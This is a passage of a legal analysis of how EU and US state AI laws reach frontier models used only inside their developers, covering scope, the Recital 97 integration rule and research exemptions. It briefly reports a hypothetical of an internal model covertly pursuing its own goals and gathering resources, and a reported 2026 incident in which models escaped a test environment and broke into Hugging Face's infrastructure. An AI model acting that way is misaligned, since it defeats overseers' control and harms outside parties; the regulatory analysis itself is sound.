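# How Far Law and Disclosure Practice Reach AI Models Used Only Inside Their Developers

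## What internal deployment is and why most duties begin at release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model or system inside the organisation that developed it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use new models internally before customers can access them, and a company may never release a model at all. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable models. Most of the duties in those laws begin at release, when the developer makes a model available to someone outside the organisation. A few begin earlier, though it is still unclear how many do in the EU.

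### Use, testing and release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, treats the phrase as an umbrella term. Examples include a legal department drafting contracts with an unreleased model and a research team letting an agent run experiments overnight. Internal deployment may last a few weeks or as long as the model is in use.

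Internal deployment comes after training, when the company is still adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It also differs from testing, at least in the narrow sense where staff run the model to find out what it can do and then discard the output. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) say internal deployment begins when a tool becomes operational, performing tasks and generating value for the company. If an engineer asks the model to fix a bug as a test and then keeps the fix, that probably counts. In practice, a company may train, test and use a model at the same time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's public document on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually issued at launch), as quoted by Pistillo, mentions "provisional internal use and evaluation"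 of several snapshots during late-stage training.

The boundary between internal deployment and release is clearer. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (statute text reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition excludes access given to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Developers often let outside evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities before launch, and a model that only staff and these testers can reach is still in-house. Once a few dozen partner firms use the model in their own business, it has been released, even if nobody else can buy it. Pilot programmes are harder to classify, because partners use the model for real work and also report its faults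 to the developer. Whether a pilot counts as release depends on which purpose is primary.

The terms are easy to confuse. Researchers speak of "internal deployment", but SB 53 calls it "internal use" and never treats it as deployment. EU law defines "deployer", but Pistillo warns that the term is narrower than what companies and researchers usually mean by internal deployment.

### Models, systems and compute thresholds

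An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is a model joined to the tools, interfaces and permissions that let it act. Stix and colleagues write about systems rather than models because the surrounding parts, such as the databases a model can search and the prompts it runs under, strongly affect what it can do. The same model can run in a chatbot or in an agent that edits the company's code, and the agent can do damage that the chatbot cannot. The European Commission explains in its guidance on agents that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also count as a system, since it usually has some form of interface.

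The difference between a model and a system matters legally in Europe. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company can place either one on the market, but it can put only a system "into service", a term that includes supply for the company's own use in the Union. The distinction matters little in California, where SB 53 regulates "frontier models" but begins its definition of an AI model with "an engineered or machine-based system".

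Both legal systems identify the models they regulate by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a crude proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue in the same notification that the model should not be classified this way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

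California's threshold is ten times the EU's and leaves no such room for argument. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains or starts to train such a model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties that affect internal use apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall within the EU's systemic-risk class but outside all three state laws.

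Neither threshold depends on release. A model crosses either one during training, when perhaps a few dozen people have seen it run, but most of the developer's resulting duties begin only at release.

### Why the duties attach to market entry

Kwon and Casper trace this pattern to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore begin when the product enters the market. This makes sense for most products. While a faulty kettle is still in the factory, it can hurt only the people who work there, whom workplace law already protects, but once it is in the shops it can hurt strangers who had no say in its design and no way to check it. Market entry also gives a regulator a date, a responsible company and a fixed version to test.

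The AI Act follows this logic for general-purpose models. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs in the preamble) links providers' obligations to placing their models on the market, which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission, however, reads this to include some purely internal uses. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to publish a transparency report, the law's main public document, before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model.

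Duties that begin at release also have a practical advantage, because someone outside the company might notice a breach. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers examine it, journalists write about it and competitors run their own comparisons. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses or has to tell it.

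Still, some regulators step in before a product is released. The same paper notes that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing. Stix and colleagues found relevant precedents in the rules for biological agents, novel chemicals and pesticides. In these fields the work can endanger people before there is any product to sell. Whether frontier AI belongs in this group depends on what a model can do while it is still in-house.

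The argument that a model can do harm while used only inside its developer rests on how companies configure and use these models. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. Internal models also have wider permissions. According to Kwon and Casper, they may read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. Companies also use their models to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Stix and colleagues worry that a model doing this work could covertly pursue its own goals and gather access and resources. Their scenario is hypothetical, and they concede that outsiders know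 very little about how companies run their internal deployments.

### The interval before release

The timing of these duties matters mainly because companies do not release each model on the day it becomes useful. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 after it had been available inside the company for about six months, according to the system card that Pistillo cites. That example is old and a poor guide to how long the interval is today, but it shows that half a year is possible.

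Recent system cards confirm the practice but don't give its length. Pistillo collects the relevant lines from three of them, all from 2026. Anthropic described "increasingly broad uptake" of Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots among its staff as training went on. It also wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deploying the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a pre-final version. Anthropic's wording suggests ordinary work by many people rather than a handful of testers, though it comes with no headcount or dates. All three passages appeared in documents about models that the companies were releasing, and a model that stays in-house has no launch document.

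### An example model

A hypothetical company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. Its revenue last year was above $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer under SB 53. It has offices in San Francisco and Dublin, and staff in both use the same internal tools. The model then reaches people in stages.

| Date | Who gets the model | Kind of access |
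|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 50 of the company's researchers, as a snapshot (a saved copy of the network at one point in training) | Testing or internal deployment, depending on what they do with it |
| 1 April | All staff, as a coding agent | Internal deployment of an AI system |
| 1 May | The teams building its successor, who put the agent to work on that model | Internal deployment for AI research |
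| 1 July | Forty partner firms | Release to selected partners |
| 1 October, or never | The public | General release |

The first partner gets access to the model four months after it becomes available inside the company, and the public gets access three months after that. By 1 July the agent has already spent two months working on its successor. In the other version of the story, the company decides in September that the model is more valuable as a private research tool and cancels the public launch. In a harder variant, the partners never get access either, so no outsider ever uses the model, even though it is far above both thresholds.

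### The laws and who enforces them

- The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not these. It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

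- The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU document on how to comply with those rules, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories. The AI Office has expected signatories to follow it since August 2025. Developers that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show the AI Office that they comply by other adequate means.

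- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Attorney General sues for violations, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law.

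- Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, the date that Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives for the governor's signature. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor wait until 1 January 2028. The Illinois Attorney General enforces it, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

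## When a model kept in-house counts as on the EU market

The EU AI Act has no specific rule on internal deployment. Whether it covers a model that only its developer uses depends on two general terms from EU product law, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". An AI system that a company's European staff use at work probably falls under the Act. It is less clear whether the model inside that system does, and this question matters more because the duties on testing, security and incidents apply to the model.

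### The wording

Article 2(1) lists who falls under the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* page gives the current text, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Three of its points matter here:

- Point (a) covers "providers placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and also those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". It applies "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", and so equally to providers "in a third country".
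- Point (b) covers deployers of AI systems whose "place of establishment" is in the Union or who "are located within the Union".
- Point (c) covers "providers and deployers of AI systems" that have their establishment or location "in a third country", on condition that "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Article 3 defines the terms. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the first two of these definitions, and Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* the third:

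- Under Article 3(9), "placing on the market" is the "first making available" of a system or general-purpose model "on the Union market".
- Under Article 3(10), "making available on the market" is the "supply" of a system or general-purpose model "for distribution or use on the Union market". It must happen "in the course of a commercial activity", and it may be either "in return for payment or free of charge".
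- Under Article 3(11), "putting into service" means "the supply of an AI system for first use". The supply can go "directly to the deployer" or be "for own use in the Union", in either case "for its intended purpose".

Only the definition of "putting into service" mentions "own use", and it applies only to systems, not models. Under Article 3(3), a developer becomes a provider when it places a model or system on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name or trademark. Under that definition, a company that has only trained a model is not yet the model's provider.

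### Four routes for an internal system

In the May 2026 version of his commentary, Pistillo works out four ways in which an internally deployed system could fall under Article 2(1).

The most direct of the four arguments relies on the company's own use. Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making something available, as other EU product laws do. On that reading, a developer supplies a system to itself when it gives its staff access. The "intended purpose" condition is also met, since the provider sets the purpose, and a company that builds a tool for its engineers intends them to use it. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. This argument needs less interpretation than the other three, because a court that rejected it would have to find another meaning for "own use".

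Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market". The AI Act requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity" but doesn't define that phrase, so he looks at other EU texts. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, explains commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". The EU's deforestation regulation includes goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company that gives its staff a coding agent has placed it on the market, even if it never offers the agent to a customer.

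Pistillo himself has doubts about this reading. It leaves almost no difference between the two terms, because placing on the market would cover internal use in a business and putting into service would cover internal use anywhere. The deforestation regulation is also a weak guide, because it states the point expressly and the AI Act does not.

Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union, wherever the developer is. A deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and Pistillo points out that the definition doesn't limit the kind of use. He gives the example of a coding agent that a company develops overseas and then makes available to staff worldwide. The technical staff in Europe could count as deployers, though the company seems a better candidate because they work under its authority rather than their own.

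Article 2(1)(c) could apply even if nobody in the EU has access to the system. Pistillo imagines a foreign company that uses a system outside the EU to automate AI research and shares the outputs with its staff in the EU, who use them. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so research reports and code should qualify.

It is unclear how far this goes. Suppose engineers in San Francisco use an agent to write part of a program that a customer in Germany then runs. The customer is literally using the agent's output in the Union. But if that were enough, the Act would cover almost any software company in the world that uses an AI coding tool and has a European customer, so a court might well require a closer link.

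The deployer and output arguments apply only to AI systems, so they can bring a coding agent under the Act but cannot by themselves show that the underlying model has been placed on the market. In his concluding summary, Pistillo states that deploying a system inside a provider "triggers the application of the AI Act". Elsewhere in the commentary he calls the question open, which seems fairer.

### From the system to the model

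Article 2(1)(a) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. The omission looks deliberate, since both provisions are in the same sentence. On a plain reading, a company could run a model in-house for years without triggering the model rules, provided it never supplied the model to anyone else.

Pistillo's main answer comes from Recital 97, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* gives in full. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

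1. The company uses a general-purpose model internally.
2. It has built the model into an AI system of its own.
3. It has put that system into service by supplying it for its own use in the Union.
4. Under Recital 97, when a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and the system "is made available on the market or put into service", the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
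5. The company has therefore placed a general-purpose model on the market, and Article 2(1)(a) applies.

The first two premises will nearly always hold at a frontier company. Companies tend to keep their most capable general models for themselves at first; Pistillo cites an early 2026 METR estimate that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. It also takes little to turn a model into a system. Recital 97 requires only that the model have further components, "such as for example a user interface", so an internal chat page would be enough. Pistillo accepts that a model outside any system stays outside the Act until the company releases or integrates it. That exception might cover a few researchers running scripts directly on the model, but hardly a tool for the whole staff.

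The third premise repeats the own-use argument, so it holds if people in the Union use the system. Most of the dispute is about the fourth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support Pistillo on this premise. They repeat the integration sentence and treat it as a case of placing on the market separate from their list of ordinary examples. He also suggests, more speculatively, that lawmakers may have left "putting into service" out of the provision on models because they thought it unnecessary. If a model counts as placed on the market whenever its system goes into service, the extra words would add little.

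Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems around them were exempt, the Act would cover internal systems built on narrower, less capable models but not those built on the most powerful ones. That would be perverse, but it would happen only if excluding the model also excluded the system. Nothing in Article 2(1) has that effect, and Pistillo himself notes that systems containing general-purpose models could remain covered. Excluding only the model would create a smaller anomaly, because a company could owe duties for an internal system but none for the model inside it, even though the model is the main source of risk.

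### The exclusion for purely internal processes

The biggest obstacle to Pistillo's argument is the sentence in Recital 97 that immediately follows the integration rule. It provides that the obligations for models "should in any case not apply" if a company uses its own model "for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to third parties and if "the rights of natural persons are not affected". Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not test his argument against it.

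The last item in the European Commission's July 2025 list of examples of placing on the market is a general-purpose AI model "used for internal processes" that either "are essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". Internal use therefore falls outside the example only if it meets neither condition. The Commission's FAQ repeats the example with both conditions.

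Pistillo's quotation stops at "internal processes", leaving out the conditions that follow. He presents the example as support for the broad reading of "placing on the market", under which any use in the provider's own business is enough. The full example suggests that ordinary internal use is not enough, because the Commission would have had no reason to add the conditions if it thought that every internal use counted.

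The full example still supports him in one respect, because it shows that, in the Commission's view, a company can place a model on the market without giving outsiders access to it. This undercuts the simplest defence, that a model cannot be on the market if nobody outside the company can use it.

The missing words also affect the Recital 97 argument, although that argument does not rest on the example. Almost every internal model is integrated into some system, so if integration were always enough, both the exclusion and the Commission's conditions would have almost no effect. It makes more sense to read integration as the general rule and purely internal processes as an exception. An internal model would then count as on the market only when it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

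The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* reaches much the same result. It answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act applies when a company uses its model only internally, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Pistillo instead treats coverage as the normal result, but given these conditions, the two disagree mainly about how many internal uses meet them.

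The exclusion may apply only to models without systemic risk. Directly after it, the recital provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", given how harmful they could be. On that reading, a company could not escape the rules for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations by keeping it for internal processes. Pistillo does not use this part of the recital, though it may be the best argument for his position.

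On a narrower reading, the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and under the same recital the obligations for models begin once a company places the model on the market. The Commission's example also makes no distinction between ordinary models and those with systemic risk. The recital contains both an "in any case not" and an "always", and does not indicate which prevails. The stated reason for "always", the possible harm from these models, favours the wider reading, since that harm does not depend on who is using the model. But that reading relies heavily on a single sentence in a preamble.

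### Recitals, markets and borders

Recitals help courts interpret a law but have limited legal force. Pistillo cites the Court of Justice's judgment in *Casa Fleischhandels* for the principle that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule". Elsewhere in the commentary, he cites a line of cases against letting a recital depart from a law's articles, and uses them to reject a generous reading of Recital 109, which concerns scientific research. A company could cite the same cases against his own use of Recital 97. It would argue that Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service and that a recital cannot add this.

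Pistillo could reply that the recital only explains what "placing on the market" means. The definition in Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution, which leaves some room for this reading. The objection also works against the companies, because Article 2 contains no exception for purely internal processes, and a company that wants one must itself rely on Recital 97. It would be awkward for that company to deny the force of the recital's sentence on integration while relying on the sentence after it.

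The ordinary meaning of "market" is a stronger objection. People normally speak of a market when one party supplies something to another, and the Blue Guide's phrase about business contexts also concerns *providing* goods. Pistillo notes that the definition of putting into service concerns use "in the Union", whereas that of making available concerns use "on the Union market". The word "market" suggests that lawmakers meant something more than an employee opening a tool at her desk. A use essential to a product fits the word better, because the company at least sells something that depends on the model.

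Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret the words "in the Union". A company may run its model on servers in Oregon while staff in Dublin use it through a browser. The location of the servers probably does not matter, since the Commission's examples of placing on the market include availability through a cloud service or a programming interface (a connection through which other software calls the model). Use in Dublin should then count as use in the Union. It is harder to say whether it would be enough for one American engineer to log in during a week in Lisbon. The text sets no minimum, but a court might hesitate to apply the whole regime on that basis.

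A company could avoid the problem by blocking access to the model from Europe. The own-use and deployer arguments would then fail because nobody would be using the model in the Union. The Recital 97 argument would also fail because its third premise would be false. Only the argument from outputs would remain, and it covers only AI systems, not models. The Commission's example might still apply if the internal model were essential to a product on sale in Europe. But the example illustrates placing a model on the *Union* market, and it is far from obvious that a model nobody in the Union can use meets that description.

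### A coding agent and a hiring tool

The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which it defines mostly by use. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An internal agent that writes and tests code for an AI company probably fits none of these, so even if the company has put the agent into service, few obligations may follow. The important obligations, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, depend on whether the model is on the market.

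If the company instead uses the same model to rank job applicants for its Dublin office, the system is very likely high-risk, because employment is on the list of high-risk uses. This is still internal deployment, since only the company's own recruiters see the rankings. The high-risk rules for such tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

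The hiring tool also changes the model's legal position. Rejecting applicants affects the rights of people in the Union, such as their right to equal treatment, so the case fits the Commission's example even if the model contributes nothing to any product. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, so the company would have duties for the model more than a year before the high-risk rules begin for the tool. A company that regards its model as purely internal therefore needs to know everything its staff do with it. For example, if a manager in Dublin used the coding agent to decide which of her team to dismiss, the model could lose the exclusion that the engineers were relying on.

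### The example model at each date

The example model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and some of its developer's staff work in Dublin. The table shows how the tests apply on each date. It does not account for the research exemptions, which could change the results for March and May.

| Date and access | Has the company put a system into service in the Union? | Is the model on the Union market? |
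|---|---|---|
| 1 March: 50 researchers | Probably not, if they only test the snapshot | Probably not |
| 1 April: all staff, as a coding agent | Yes, through use in Dublin | Disputed |
| 1 May: teams building the successor | Yes, as in April | Still disputed |
| 1 July: 40 partner firms | Yes | Yes, if a partner can use it in the Union |
| 1 October: the public | Yes | Yes, if the launch includes the Union |
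| No release at all | Yes, while Dublin uses it | Disputed, as in April |

In March, how and where the researchers use the snapshot matters more than how many of them use it. If some of them are in Dublin and move from testing it to using it for their daily work, the company has arguably begun its own use a month before the official rollout.

In April all staff in both offices get the agent, and the own-use argument for the system is strong. The model's status depends on what the agent does. If staff use it only for internal dashboards and meeting notes, the exclusion for purely internal processes fits well, and the company would be covered only if the "always" sentence in Recital 97 overrides that exclusion. If the agent maintains the software through which customers use the company's existing models, the company's case is much closer to the Commission's example.

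Work on the successor, from 1 May, may be the most dangerous use of the model, but it adds only limited support for treating the model as on the EU market. The Commission's test is whether a process is essential for *providing* a product or service, and the successor is not yet a product. The company could argue that development comes before provision. A regulator could answer that the company is building the successor to sell it, and that no customer would receive it without this work. The company's argument fits the wording better, at least until the successor goes on sale.

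The July release to forty partners puts the model on the EU market if even one of them can use it in the EU. The small number of partners doesn't matter, and neither does whether they pay, since Article 3(10) includes supply free of charge. If all forty are American firms using the model in America, it may not be on the EU market even though the company has released it.

That could change if one of the partners builds the model into a product it sells in Germany. According to the Commission's guidelines, the model would then count as on the Union market. The original developer would be its provider, unless it had excluded use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". Weil therefore advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to write such an exclusion into their contracts.

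If the company's in-house use in April counts as placing the model on the market, giving outsiders access in July changes little in law. A model is placed on the market when it is *first* made available, and the Commission regards it as the same model throughout its development and use, even if the same provider trains it further. The company would therefore have owed the duties of a provider since April.

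The remaining case is a model that the company never releases. Suppose the company cancels the partner programme and the public launch, but keeps using the model to write code for an accounting program that it sells to European businesses. The customers run ordinary software that the model helped to write, but they never interact with the model itself.

Whether the model is on the market then depends on the word "essential", which the guidelines don't define. It could mean that the company could not provide the product without the model. A company whose engineers use the agent to save time could then say they would manage without it, only more slowly. It could also mean that the model does a central part of the work as the company organises it. On this reading, an agent that writes and maintains most of the program is essential, even though people could in theory take over.

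The second reading seems more workable. Almost any process can be replaced given enough time and staff, so under a strict test the Commission's example would cover almost nothing. Coverage would also depend on a hypothetical that only the company could assess. Still, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and a model that writes an occasional function would probably not be covered under either reading. The product case offers the strongest grounds for covering a model that no outsider uses, especially when staff in Dublin work with the agent.

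### The dispute since the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made the Act's scope a practical question. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 16 September, Andrš (2026) starts from the finding in OpenAI's technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She concludes that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume these models are exempt. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that help create their own successors, since that work often takes place in-house.

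Zhang Ying emphasises the opposite risk in a Chinese commentary in Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026; roughly "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before market entry, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying it there for the first time. Zhang concludes that these three definitions together create a structural loophole for unreleased models, but allows that there is room for interpretation. The argument is strongest for a model still being tested and weaker for one that staff already use as a working tool, because of the integration sentence in Recital 97.

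The incident also shows a limit of the Commission's example. A model that breaks into another organisation's systems may well affect people's rights, for instance by exposing their personal data. But the example concerns processes for which a company *uses* a model, and OpenAI was not using its models to attack Hugging Face. Arguably, a process is no longer "purely internal" once it reaches someone else's servers. That would remove the exclusion, but would not by itself show that OpenAI had placed the model on the market.

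The Commission has acted without publicly settling whether a model kept in-house counts as on the EU market. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

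In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

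These requests are weak evidence that the Commission thinks the Act covers internal-only models. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer other general-purpose models in Europe, so the AI Office can question them as providers of those models without deciding whether the Act covers an unreleased one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

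The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Enforcement of the model rules began only a few months ago, so disputes over them have had little time to reach the Court.

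## The EU exemptions for research and development

An in-house system or model that falls within the general scope of the EU AI Act may still qualify for a research exemption. AI companies describe much of their internal work as research, so a broad exemption could exclude most internal deployment from the Act. Three provisions are relevant.

| Provision | What it exempts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
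| Article 2(6) | Systems and models, with their output, that a developer has "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research | They can have no other purpose |
| Article 2(8) | "Any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they enter the market or service | It ends at market entry or first use, and excludes tests in real-world conditions |
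| Article 3(63) | Models used for "research, development or prototyping activities", which fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model | It ends when the company places the model on the market |

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the "scientific-use exemption" and Article 2(8) the "development-phase exemption". The first applies to finished systems already used in research, and the second applies to work on systems not yet in use.

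### Building a model and using it

Article 2(8) exempts ordinary development, so a company can train and test a model in Dublin without obligations under the Act, even if it plans to sell the result. Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the exemption covers "product-oriented research", but the company must comply once it puts the resulting system into service or on the market. Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exemption covers every stage before that point, from early experiments with architectures to pretraining and safety training, although the word "any" suggests that it does.

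The exemption covers activity "regarding" a system or model that is not yet in service or on the market, but not work that a company does *with* a model. If a company uses its coding agent to write training code for its next model, the work on the next model is exempt. The agent is not exempt under Pistillo's reading of Article 2(8), because it is already in service.

The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as temporary tests of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act never defines "real-world conditions". They imagine a diagnostic system that listens in a hospital room and sends data to the developer's lab without showing the doctors anything. They think this may still count as real-world testing, because the developer is trying out the system for its intended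 purpose.

A company could test a coding agent in much the same way, by running it silently on its engineers' live code and comparing the agent's proposals with theirs. It is hard to say whether this is a laboratory test, because a software company's office is both its laboratory and the place where it will use the agent. The answer matters less than in the hospital case, because the Act's detailed conditions for real-world testing concern high-risk systems, and a coding agent probably isn't one.

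It is unclear whether the exemption covers the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still a laboratory test, though one that went wrong, and that nobody was testing the models for their intended purpose on another company's servers. A regulator could answer that the exemption assumes the work stays in the laboratory. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where they affected the EU. Those questions don't reveal how the Commission interprets Article 2(8).

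Article 3(63) gives companies a broader exemption, at least for the model itself, because it does not require the research to be "scientific" or to be the model's "sole" purpose. Read literally, the article excludes any model that a company uses for AI research before placing it on the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, however capable the model is. The duties for general-purpose models therefore do not apply to it.

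The exclusion in Article 3(63) ends when the company places the model on the market. If building the model into an internal system counts as doing so, as Pistillo argues from Recital 97, the exclusion no longer applies. The same recital also states the exclusion more strictly, requiring research, development and prototyping to be the model's "sole purpose". Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how the Act affects AI researchers, note that this requirement appears only in a non-binding recital. They also ask how prototyping could be the sole purpose of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

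For the example model, Article 2(8) covers the researchers' tests of the snapshot on 1 March. By 1 May the successor is exempt, but the agent helping to build it is not, because staff in Dublin have been using the agent since April. The status of the model inside the agent is still disputed. Article 3(63) strengthens the company's case, but less so if research must be the sole purpose, because the whole staff has been using the model for ordinary coding.

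### What "specifically", "sole" and "scientific" exclude

Article 2(6) is the narrowest of the three exemptions and the only one that clearly still applies after a company has put a system into service.

The word "specifically" in the exemption refers to the developer's purpose in building the system. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a commercial tool for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The tool is not exempt, because the company built it for use on patients. They are less sure about a team that starts building a melanoma detector for hospitals but decides during development to finish it purely for research. Under a strict reading, the detector would not be exempt, which they consider illogical.

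Recital 109 seems broader than Article 2(6). It exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, so use alone might be enough to qualify. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot override an article, and Article 2(6) requires both development and use for science.

The word "sole" in Article 2(6) excludes systems with several purposes, and a general-purpose model will nearly always have several. Pistillo suggests that, because the article refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", a company might build a special research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. Even if that worked, any duties that already applied to the model would remain.

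The Act does not define "scientific". Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the company puts the resulting system into service or on the market. Under the same recital, "any other AI system" used for research and development remains subject to the Act, so using a system for research does not by itself exempt it.

Wernick and Meding treat corporate research units as a borderline case for the scientific research exemption. They cite commentators who accept that work at a unit such as Google Health could qualify in some circumstances. Meszaros and colleagues treat an organisation's public or private status as only an indication, and consider the decisive question to be whether the activity is exclusively scientific research.

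Wernick and Meding also doubt that Article 2(6) applies to general-purpose models. Neither Article 2(6) nor Article 2(8) mentions such models, and the Act has separate research exceptions for them in Article 3(63) and the recitals. Pistillo does apply Article 2(6) to them. His reading seems better, because the Act's separate duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones, so the words "AI models" in Article 2(6) would have very little effect if they didn't cover those models.

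### The analogy with chemicals law

To separate scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo draws on a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research is "any scientific development related to product development" or to the further development of a substance. It can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

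Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions:

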